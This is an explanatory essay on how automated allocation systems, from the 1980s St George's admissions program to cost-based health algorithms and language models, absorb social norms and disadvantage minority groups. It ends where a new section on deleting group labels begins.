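# How AI systems absorb social norms and hierarchies, and how their allocation decisions can overlook minorities

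## Background: social norms, hierarchy and machines that decide who gets what

Institutions increasingly use software to help make allocation decisions, which determine who receives a limited good, such as a university place, a job, a loan or medical care, and who bears a burden, such as a fraud investigation. Designers usually fit this software to records of earlier decisions, to large collections of human writing, or to people's judgments about which answers are good. All of this material comes from societies that rank some groups above others, and the software can reproduce that ranking even if nobody involved wants it to. The problem is older than current AI, and one standard case is a program that a London medical school used in the early 1980s.

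### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School had far more applicants than places. Its assessors rejected about three-quarters of them on the written application alone, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed received an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself an assessor, set out to automate this step. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms and wrote a program to mimic the process. He wanted to save time, and he hoped a program would be fairer than a panel whose members did not always apply the same standard.

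Franglen kept adjusting the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three points on average.

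The effect was discovered by chance. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an open office door in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school, and seeing an administrator using the program. He asked the administrator to enter the same application first as a white man's and then as a non-white woman's. The first version scored 19 and the second 37. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties.

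Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission published its findings in *Medical school admissions* in February 1988, concluding that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

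The 60 lost interviews affected 3 per cent of the 2,000 applicants, but they were equal to about one in eight of the interviews the school held, because it interviewed only about a quarter of applicants, or roughly 500 people. If those 60 had been interviewed and had done as well as everyone else who was, they would have received about 40 offers a year. This is an upper bound, since the Commission's figure of 60 was a maximum.

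St George's nevertheless had a better record than most other London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing. They also pointed out that a school's intake means little unless one knows who applied, and at the time nobody collected that information.

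Later evidence suggests their worry was justified. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, researchers followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, after the scandal. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to gain a place than others, even after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names on forms. Schools that had never used Franglen's program evidently followed the same norm.

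St George's accepted the findings, revised its procedures and offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

### Following a norm and endorsing it

A social norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group share and expect of one another. Here, a default norm is a social standard that a system applies when nobody has told it which standard to use. The preference for European names at St George's was an almost pure example, because no admissions policy called for it and Franglen took it from past decisions. When an internal review found that name and birthplace affected the score, he answered that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

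People can follow a norm without believing, on reflection, that it is right. William Evans, the junior administrator whom Collier found at the screen, had objected to the program in 1984. His line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, and two years later he was still running it. Other staff did not know what the program contained. Some, in Collier's view, were simply racist and sexist, and presumably endorsed the result. All of them contributed to the same outcome, which is all that a file of past decisions records. A system fitted to that file therefore picks up the norm people followed, even if many of them would have rejected it if asked.

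Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". This is fair as far as the evidence goes, but automation removed the inconsistency that Franglen disliked, so the penalty now fell on every applicant it covered, year after year. The school had also written the penalty into the program as a number that an investigator could read, which is partly why the Commission could prove discrimination at St George's.

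Structural injustice, a term supplied by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, is the usual name for disadvantage that ordinary rules and practices produce together, without anyone needing to intend it. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) says that it exists when the combined actions of many people and institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or abundance. She distinguished it from an individual's wrongful act and from a state's deliberate repression. On her account, most people help sustain such a structure by following accepted rules out of habit while they pursue their immediate goals.

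One of Young's examples is Sandy, a fictional single mother who comes close to homelessness because of low pay, rents and other everyday circumstances of a market economy, although nobody has singled her out. Jonathan Wolff discusses the case in Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). He cautions that powerful actors sometimes build harmful structures on purpose, so the line between structural injustice and culpability is less sharp than Young drew it. He also cautions that a structure can harm people without wronging them. When shoppers move online, for example, some shops close, and whether that is an injustice is debatable. Wolff considers harms to already disadvantaged groups the clearest candidates for structural injustice.

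St George's only partly fits Young's description. The administrators saving time, the committee that reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong, and the staff who never asked how it worked all seem to have been following accepted practice. But an identifiable institution also broke the law, and a manager who knew of the problem told a subordinate to keep quiet. Young accepted that a case can involve both accepted practice and individual wrongdoing, and held that finding one party guilty does not absolve the others who took part.

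A selection system can also pass on structural injustice without making any mistakes. An abstract in Aarhus University's *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that if a society distributes merit unjustly, a procedure that identifies merit accurately will pick up the injustice and may extend it, in a way that a more random procedure would not. Among the 1990 applicants, for example, part of the gap in acceptances arose because minority applicants were on average less well qualified and applied later. Removing the penalty for names would not have changed that part of the gap. Whether this is unjust depends on why the qualifications differed, which an admissions score cannot show.

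### Harm in allocation and harm in portrayal

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm that people had tended to group together as "bias". *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) restates the distinction. An allocational harm occurs when members of a social group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, typically in employment, finance or housing. A representational harm occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. The paper's examples of representational harm include image searches for "doctor" that return more men than women, and software that labels photographs of female doctors "nurse".

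The two harms affect different people. The St George's program denied interviews to particular applicants, who could in principle be listed, whereas a demeaning portrayal affects every member of the group, including those who never use the system. The harms can also occur separately. The public never saw the St George's scores, so the program took interviews away from people without spreading any portrayal of them.

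It is no longer safe to assume that language systems seldom allocate anything. Katzman and colleagues could still write in 2023 that systems for processing images and language seldom do, and are therefore less prone to allocational harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on language models in hiring, exam scoring and decisions about credit and funding. It also describes how representational harm can lead to allocational harm. Skewed portrayals in the training text can leave a model with assumptions about who is qualified, creditworthy or deserving of a service, and these assumptions matter when someone asks the model to choose. The paper adds a third type, quality-of-service harm, which means that a system works less well for some users, such as speakers of a non-standard dialect.

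### Minority groups and minority preferences

"Minority" can describe a group or a preference, and different mechanisms affect each. A minority group consists of people who share an identity or circumstance and are few, or hold little power, in the population concerned. The definition includes power because a group can be disadvantaged without being small. For example, women made up nearly half of British medical school entrants by 1988, and the St George's program still marked them down. A minority preference is a want or value that is less widely held than competing ones, whatever group the people who hold it belong to.

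The rejected applicants at St George's belonged to minority groups, but they wanted what every other applicant wanted, a place at medical school. They lost because the program treated a fact about them as a reason to rank them lower. A minority can also lose simply because fewer people share its preference. Suppose a town can pay for one new facility, and 70 per cent of residents want a sports hall while 30 per cent want a music room. If the town decides by vote, it builds the sports hall and the music lovers get nothing, even though nobody has inferred anything about who they are. They may come from every background in the town. Hiding names from the decision-maker would therefore not help them, though it would have helped the applicants at St George's.

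Minority groups often have minority preferences. For example, speakers of a minority language are a minority group, and their wish for services in that language is a minority preference. A system can disadvantage them both in how it scores them and in how it counts their preferences.

### Three kinds of allocator

The simplest automated allocator gives each person a score, calculated from their record by a formula or model, and selects everyone at or above a cut-off. If there are 500 interviews to give, the cut-off is the score of the 500th-best applicant. A 15-point penalty on one group then excludes only those members who would otherwise have cleared the cut-off by less than 15 points. The group's strongest applicants still get through, which makes the penalty hard to notice from outside.

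Scores also allocate burdens. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how the Dutch government's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. A score can go wrong even without penalizing group membership if it predicts the wrong quantity, as when an American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were.

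A budget rule, by contrast, divides a sum of money among options based on what many people want, or on estimates of how much each option would benefit them, without needing to rank the people themselves. The result depends on how the rule combines these preferences or estimates. A rule that seeks the largest total satisfaction can keep funding the same majority's choices, while a proportional rule gives a group control over a share of the money roughly proportional to its size.

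The newest kind of allocator is a language model. Someone describes the candidates in ordinary words, perhaps with some instructions, and the model replies with a choice, a ranking or a grade, so nobody has to write a formula. Researchers have tested models on decisions such as whether to fund a startup, approve a credit card or issue a passport. When the instructions don't define the standard, as in a request for "the most suitable applicant", the model applies default norms from its training. The influence of a surname is spread across a very large number of numerical settings in the model, so an investigator can't look it up in a line of code as one could at St George's.

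That training happens in stages. Developers first gather an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Ziems and colleagues note that this material leans heavily towards English, and that a small, active share of internet users wrote most of what is on the web. Developers then filter the collection for quality, which favours some kinds of writing over others. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in what remains. At this point it can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

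Post-training, the next stage of training, shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of instructions with good responses. They also pay or ask people, called annotators, to compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then adjust the model towards the kind of answer that annotators prefer, often using a reward model that gives each answer a single score. The pool of annotators can be very small. Peking University, for example, hired 28 to build one widely known set of comparisons about safety. Some developers now hand part of the judging to another AI model, which applies principles the developer has written. This moves the choice of norms from the annotators to whoever writes the principles.

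## How a model learns which social norms to treat as normal

The St George's program copied a panel's gradings without inferring what the panel's members valued. Many later systems treat people's choices as evidence of what those people want, and are designed to deliver more of it. A job-matching service does this when it offers users more of the kind of work they accepted before. Developers do it in post-training when they use annotators' choices between answers to build a reward model. Inferring values from behaviour requires an assumption about why people chose as they did, and the usual assumption is least accurate for people who had few options.

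### Inferring values from choices

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference that they read off from someone's behaviour. In the simplest theory, people always choose the option with the highest utility, a number that stands for how much they value it. Real people are less consistent, so researchers usually allow for some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which the probability of choosing an option c rises with the exponential of its expected utility U(c):

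P(c) ∝ exp(b × U(c))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1. The number b measures how reliably people pick what they value most. At b = 0 they choose at random, and as b grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time.

Suppose a woman can take a night cleaning job, which has a utility of 2 for her, or have no income, which has a utility of 0. A day job would have a utility of 5, but nobody has offered her one. With b set to 1, the probability that she takes the night job is e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent. Now suppose a learning system records how many people in her position take the night job, and wrongly assumes that they turned down the day job to do so. To explain the 88 per cent, it has to infer that they prefer the night job by 2 points. They actually prefer the day job by 3 points, and only about 5 per cent would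 have chosen the night job if both had been on offer.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the general form of this mistake, in which a person picks from one set of options while the machine assumes they picked from another. The damage varies widely between cases, and under certain conditions the expected loss is zero. In the example, if the job-matching service only ever has night work to offer, its error does the woman no harm, because she would take the work anyway. The error starts to hurt her when a day job comes up and the service sends it to someone else.

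A system can also know what options people have but miss their consequences. *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) gives the extreme example of a machine that observes slaves. It might assume that they choose to work instead of doing nothing, because it overlooks the punishment for not working, which is far worse than the work. In the paper's everyday example, people who buy single items when a larger pack is cheaper per item look careless with money, but they may not have enough cash for the pack.

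Researchers have tried to infer preferences more accurately by modelling why people choose badly. The method in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) estimates a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and temptations. In a simple simulated world, it produced the same kinds of explanation as human judges, and it kept several explanations when the evidence fitted them all. But a designer must decide in advance which kinds of error to look for, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of known biases may omit important ones. Letting the machine learn the biases from the same data doesn't solve this, because the data also fit absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want. Designers therefore need information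 from outside the choice data about what else people could have chosen and what would have happened to them if they had.

### When people come to want less

The woman in the example still wants the day job, so a system that learned her true options could correct its estimate. The problem is harder when hardship changes what a person wants. The political theorist Jon Elster named such wants "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book titled after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

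The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty and inequality. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes his observation that people who have had a life of misfortune and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people from more fortunate circumstances. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses Jayamma, an Indian brick-kiln worker who earned less than the men around her and accepted it as the way things were. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well someone is doing, and proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be.

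Gabriel argues that an AI system that responds only to preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. The problem remains even if the system infers preferences perfectly. Suppose the cleaner stops thinking of day work as something for people like her and comes to value the two jobs equally. A system that learns her preferences accurately will then count no loss to her when the day jobs go to others.

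*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on feminist and critical race scholarship, which holds that gendered and racial power relations shape people's preferences about work, care, risk, obedience and speaking up for themselves. The last of these matters a great deal for allocation, because a system that gives more to people who ask for more will give less to people who have learned not to ask.

This doesn't mean a designer should overrule what disadvantaged people say they want. An outsider can easily dismiss a real minority preference, such as a wish to live near relatives or follow a religious rule, as a product of oppression. Gabriel considers replacing people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were rational and well informed, but notes that someone must then choose how to filter them. He finds more promise in objective interests such as health, security, shelter, education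 and self-worth, because people disagree less about them. These still don't settle whose interests come first when there isn't enough for everyone. A more modest check is to offer people a better option and see whether they take it. This would identify a cleaner who still wants day work, but might miss one who has given up on it.

### Defaults in written text

Language models learn mostly from text, and writers tend to mention what they don't expect readers to assume. An English-language newspaper is more likely to write "a woman firefighter" or "a Black novelist" than "a man firefighter" or "a white novelist". Linguists call the identities that are mentioned "marked" and those that normally go unmentioned "unmarked". A model trained to predict the next piece of text learns this pattern. When a user asks for a story about a novelist without giving details, the model still has to supply a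 name, a pronoun and perhaps a spouse. Unless post-training has changed its behavior, it follows default norms, choosing the details that were most expected in the text it learned from.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) tested how ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 portrayed people in response to open-ended requests that left identity unspecified. Some requests involved two people of unequal standing, such as a star student helping a struggling one. The researchers inferred the characters' gender and race from pronouns and names. Characters from minority groups were often missing, and when they did appear, they tended to be the one who needed help. By the researchers' measure, some groups were hundreds or even thousands of times more likely to appear in a subordinate role than in a representative or empowering one. Names are an imperfect guide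 to race, and the figures don't show how current models behave, because all five models date from 2023 or earlier and current ones have been through different post-training. The study did establish that leaving identity out of a request doesn't prevent these biases, because the model supplies the identity itself.

Models pick up national assumptions in the same way. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without saying which country's law applies. The model has to assume a country. Tests of models' legal ability rely mainly on English and often on American law, and Kazeev and Phan regard an unstated American default as an accident of how developers train and test these systems. They propose that the model use clues such as the user's language or location or, better still, ask the user.

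The values a model expresses can tilt in the same direction. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers asked the later models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results in most cases, but not all. These models, too, are no longer the newest. Such a prompt also may not change a model's default values. According to Kazeev and Phan, research from 2025 indicates that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses on request depend on different internal mechanisms. A model assessing an applicant uses its default values unless someone has prompted it to use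 others.

A model that matches a country's survey average can still be unfair to that country's minorities. The average Jordanian or American answer is mostly the majority's answer, so a model that reproduced it exactly would also reproduce whatever the majority thinks of everyone else. Kazeev and Phan write that a model "gives bias a menu" when it faithfully encodes each population's usual view of gender roles or outsiders.

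### Telling a norm from a habit

Text and records show what people commonly do. A common behaviour is a norm only if a group expects it and reacts when someone departs from it. A system meant to respect a community's norms must be able to distinguish them from behaviour that is merely common.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Reading the Room*. Two AI agents discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer, built on the small model Gemma 3 4B, could see their reasoning only if its own messages followed a rule that nobody had told it, such as including a star or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered "No response". The researchers used 48 such rules and made them arbitrary so that the newcomer could not already know them from training.

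A newcomer with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed, even when a much stronger Claude Sonnet model took its place. The researchers then added a separate component that analysed transcripts of the group and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. The messages followed the rule 69 per cent of the time when Gemma 4 31B ran this component, and about 35 per cent with two smaller models.

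Next the researchers gave the established agents personal habits, such as writing only in lower case. Nobody enforced these, so the newcomer could safely ignore them. It copied them anyway, and the models best at following the real rule copied the most habits. In one run the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the component's written summary of the rule also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. Components designed to take refusals into account copied somewhat less, but still copied some habits.

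Finally, the researchers made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Although the component had information about the limit, it kept copying, which left little room for the answer. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier experiments found that they copy fewer of them when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

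The models failed to separate what the group enforced from what some of its members happened to do, although the habits they copied broke none of the group's norms. The rules were artificial and most of the models were small, and stronger ones may do better. But the newcomer could see which messages were refused, which is clearer evidence than most real records provide. A file of hiring decisions may show that managers usually chose applicants with certain surnames, but not whether anyone would have objected to a different choice. A system that treats everything common as required will turn that practice into a rule.

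### Should a system follow the norms it finds?

Even if a system could identify norms perfectly, that would not settle whether it should follow them. One argument for following them is that every instruction has gaps, which norms can fill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot with a human worker, each of whom must carry boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way. The robot's reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom add unwritten terms to it. She walks around the vase because she knows that she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

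Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI will need the same support, because nobody can write a complete list of instructions. They want systems that can predict what the people concerned would judge wrongful. They don't propose building in one community's values, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right action depends on the setting. Breaking a vase to deliver boxes may be fine if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred. They treat predicting such judgments as separate from learning preferences, because norms belong to groups and partly shape what people prefer, since people consider how others will react when they choose.

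This argument applies even to norms that look useless. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) discusses the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They also keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. These rules have moral and religious meaning, so a machine that learned only the useful steps of making arrows would offend the Awá.

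Such rules may serve the group indirectly. In the paper's computer simulations, members watched whether others punished violations and left if they lost confidence in enforcement. Rules that had no direct benefit but were easy to uphold gave them more chances to watch. Groups with many of these rules were more likely to survive when members wrongly suspected that enforcement had declined, and they broke up faster when it had. But when the rules were burdensome to uphold, groups with many of them collapsed quickly.

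The Awá example also shows that a norm can burden people who depart from it. One man makes very long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that had learned the arrow rules well would also class his arrows as wrong. The simulations help to explain why a group benefits from such rules, but they don't address whether the burden on people like him is fair.

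Fernandes and colleagues modelled a related danger for small groups. In their simulation, people cooperate within their own group and refuse to cooperate with the other one. Everyone then receives an AI system that faithfully serves its user's aims and reduces mistakes. Groups of equal size gain equally, but when one group is larger, its members gain more, and their advantage grows with the size of the majority and the quality of the AI. Members of the larger group benefit more from avoiding mistakes because more of their encounters are with people who cooperate with them. The model uses simple assumptions and no data about real groups, but it shows that giving everyone the same obedient system can widen a gap between groups when people use it to follow a norm of favouring their own.

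Kazeev and Phan argue for aligning AI to what people aspire to, rather than mainly to existing preferences and norms. They propose a fixed minimum standard, under which a system should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it should adapt to local custom in language, manners and holidays, and also in real trade-offs such as individual independence against family duty. It should not adapt to values that violate the minimum standard.

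Kazeev and Phan support this with a series of surveys. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections is common. In the European Union, 68 per cent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. An AI that helped each user get ahead by local custom would favour people with connections at the expense of those without. Kazeev and Phan see these attitudes as sensible adaptations to bad institutions, which is close to what Sen said of individuals. By their count, well over two billion adults also live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. That total includes every adult in those countries, many of whom don't share the majority view.

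One objection is that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that every defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part can be judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system's own estimates indicate, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

Kazeev and Phan write that values such as gender roles have no outside benchmark and "must be aggregated", yet they also want the floor to stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation. The floor's stated criteria don't ensure this because they don't include equal treatment. A law that penalised a minority could apply predictably to everyone it covered, and an honest, accurate and competent system could help to carry it out. Kazeev and Phan say that respect for the rule of law does not mean obeying every statute, but protecting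 minorities from an unjust one requires another principle, which the floor doesn't contain.

A norm-learning system that studied only the staff at St George's would have kept the program's penalty for non-European names, because the staff went along with it. A system that also took account of the courts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield intend, would have learned that British society had outlawed racial discrimination. Kazeev and Phan's floor would have ruled out the penalty for the same reason. Both approaches give the right answer here because a statute existed, and both would have been less dependable in a country without one.

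Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with norms suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate and agree on. For an admissions program, this would mean asking what a good admissions assessor does and including applicants in the discussion. Kazeev and Phan object that people who hold discriminatory values could write those values into the agreement. Minorities with few representatives in the negotiation face this risk, so how the agreement is reached matters as much as the principle of seeking one.

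Without such an arrangement, the institution that runs the system sets the standard. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes into account everyone it affects. The St George's program was a success by the first measure, since it saved time and matched the panel's judgment, but nothing in its design required anyone to consult the applicants it turned away. Korinek and Balwit expect that closing the gap between direct and social alignment will generally take outside intervention, because the people who could fix a system are not the ones it harms.

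## How scoring systems give less to people with the same need

A scoring system applies the same cut-off to everyone, but two people with the same need can still land on opposite sides of it. This can happen because the score predicts the wrong quantity, or because the model fits most people well but a small group badly. Institutions often try to prevent both problems by removing race or nationality from the data, but this seldom works. The same faults also affect who gets checked for fraud.

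### Predicting cost in place of need

Need is hard to record. A hospital's files show what it spent on a patient, but not how much that patient would gain from extra help. Designers therefore often train a model to predict a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for need. Cost is a common choice in health care because insurers already track it and sicker people usually cost more to treat.

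The trouble starts when people with the same illness don't get the same care. Suppose that

recorded cost = need × access

where access is 1.0 for people who get all the care they need and 0.7 for people who get 70 per cent of it. A support programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is at least 70. Even if the model predicts every cost perfectly, it produces these results:

| Need | Cost at access 1.0 | Result | Cost at access 0.7 | Result |
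|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | Not selected | 42 | Not selected |
| 80 | 80 | Selected | 56 | Not selected |
| 100 | 100 | Selected | 70 | Selected |
| 120 | 120 | Selected | 84 | Selected |

Someone with full access qualifies at a need of 70, while someone with reduced access has to be 43 per cent sicker, with a need of 100. If need is spread evenly from 0 to 120 in both groups, the programme takes 42 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the second. More data would not help, because the model already predicts cost perfectly.

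### The health-care cost algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health.

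The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

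At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia were also worse at the same score. Overall, Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2), but their costs were only 12 per cent higher. A quick check would have missed the problem because Black patients had a slightly higher average score, and at any given score the two groups went on to cost about the same.

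Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons. Poorer patients can struggle to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children, even with insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered. The algorithm's scores could reflect all of this even if no one at its manufacturer knew about it.

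The researchers used a simulation to measure the effect on selection. They swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The rise to 46.5 per cent came from a simulation that used patients' illnesses as they turned out, which no model could have known in advance. People often misread it as the effect of changing the target, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* when they write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the rise. Three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained in the same way on different targets are a better guide to what a new target can achieve. The Black share of the highest-scoring 3 per cent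 was 14.1 per cent when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the Black share, but left it far below 46.5 per cent.

The illness model was only slightly worse than the cost model at finding patients with high spending. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, against 16.5 per cent for those the cost model ranked highest. A health system that mainly wants to save money might prefer the cost model. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost is reasonable for a programme partly meant to reduce it, but note that care management works mostly by preventing medical crises and does not lower costs overall.

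Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, close to the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised their share to 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the target, from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

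The evidence for this explanation is strong, because the researchers could see what the algorithm was built to predict and the repair worked on a second, much larger set of data. They may have understated the gap. A file lists a chronic condition only after someone has diagnosed it, so people who see doctors less often will also have unrecorded illnesses. There is less evidence about what happened to patients afterwards. The paper describes a plan to put the repair into a later version of the product, but the 84 per cent figure comes from a test on existing data and does not show who received care. This manufacturer was not unusual. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a company that did well by that standard had no reason to look for the problem.

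### A liver score that looks five years ahead

A target can also disadvantage people by covering too short a period. Since 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain's health service, has used a Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered many of the livers that become available. The score estimates how much longer each patient on the waiting list would live with the liver than without it, counting only the next five years, and the patient with the largest gain is offered the liver first.

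A 30-year-old might live for two years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a 60-year-old might live for one year without it and 12 years with it. The transplant would give the younger patient 38 more years and the older one 11. Within the five-year limit, however, the younger patient gains three years and the older one four, so the liver goes to the older patient. Almost everyone who does well after a transplant reaches the limit, so their ranking depends mostly on who would die soonest without one.

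Some liver specialists have said that this makes it very hard for younger patients to reach the top of the list, however ill they are. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and several colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, when the score was still in use. The health service defends the score by saying it reduces deaths on the waiting list and gets more total benefit from the available livers. It could do both and still put younger patients at a disadvantage. Putting the people closest to death first is a defensible aim, and forecasts beyond five years are less certain. But the limit on the forecast is a technical setting, and few patients would guess that it affects how much their age counts.

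### Why training favours the majority

Suppose a designer avoids all this and finds a perfect record of need. A small group can still get worse predictions, because of how training works. A model starts with some rule for turning inputs into predictions, and training adjusts that rule to make the average error as small as possible. If a minority group supplies 5 per cent of the records, then

average error = 0.95 × (majority's error) + 0.05 × (minority's error)

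An improvement for the majority therefore counts 19 times as much as an equal improvement for the minority. This matters when the same input means different things in different groups, so that no single rule suits everyone.

A model might estimate a person's need from the number of times they visited a clinic last year. In the majority, each visit corresponds to 10 units of need. Members of the minority live further away and go half as often for the same illness, so each of their visits corresponds to 20. The model has no data on group membership, so it multiplies everyone's visits by the same number. If the minority makes up 5% of the training data, both groups make similar numbers of visits, and training minimises the average squared error, as is common, the best number is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5.

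Suppose a majority member with a need of 40 and a minority member with a need of 80 each made four visits. Both get a prediction of 42. With a cut-off of 50, the programme rejects the minority member, whose need is 30 units above it.

A number halfway between the two groups, 15 per visit, would make the errors the same size for both. Both predictions would then be 60, 20 too high for one person and 20 too low for the other. But if everyone made four visits, this would raise the average squared error from 76 to 400, so training would not produce it. If training minimised the average absolute error instead, the best number would be exactly 10, and the minority's records would not affect it.

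Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve this. With a million records, the minority would supply 50,000 and still have 5 per cent of the weight. The model needs data that distinguishes the groups, such as the distance to the clinic, or designers have to give the minority's errors more weight. Even then, the model has few examples to learn from when a group is small, since fifty people in a file of 1,000 may include only two or three with a particular illness.

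### Why deleting the group label fails

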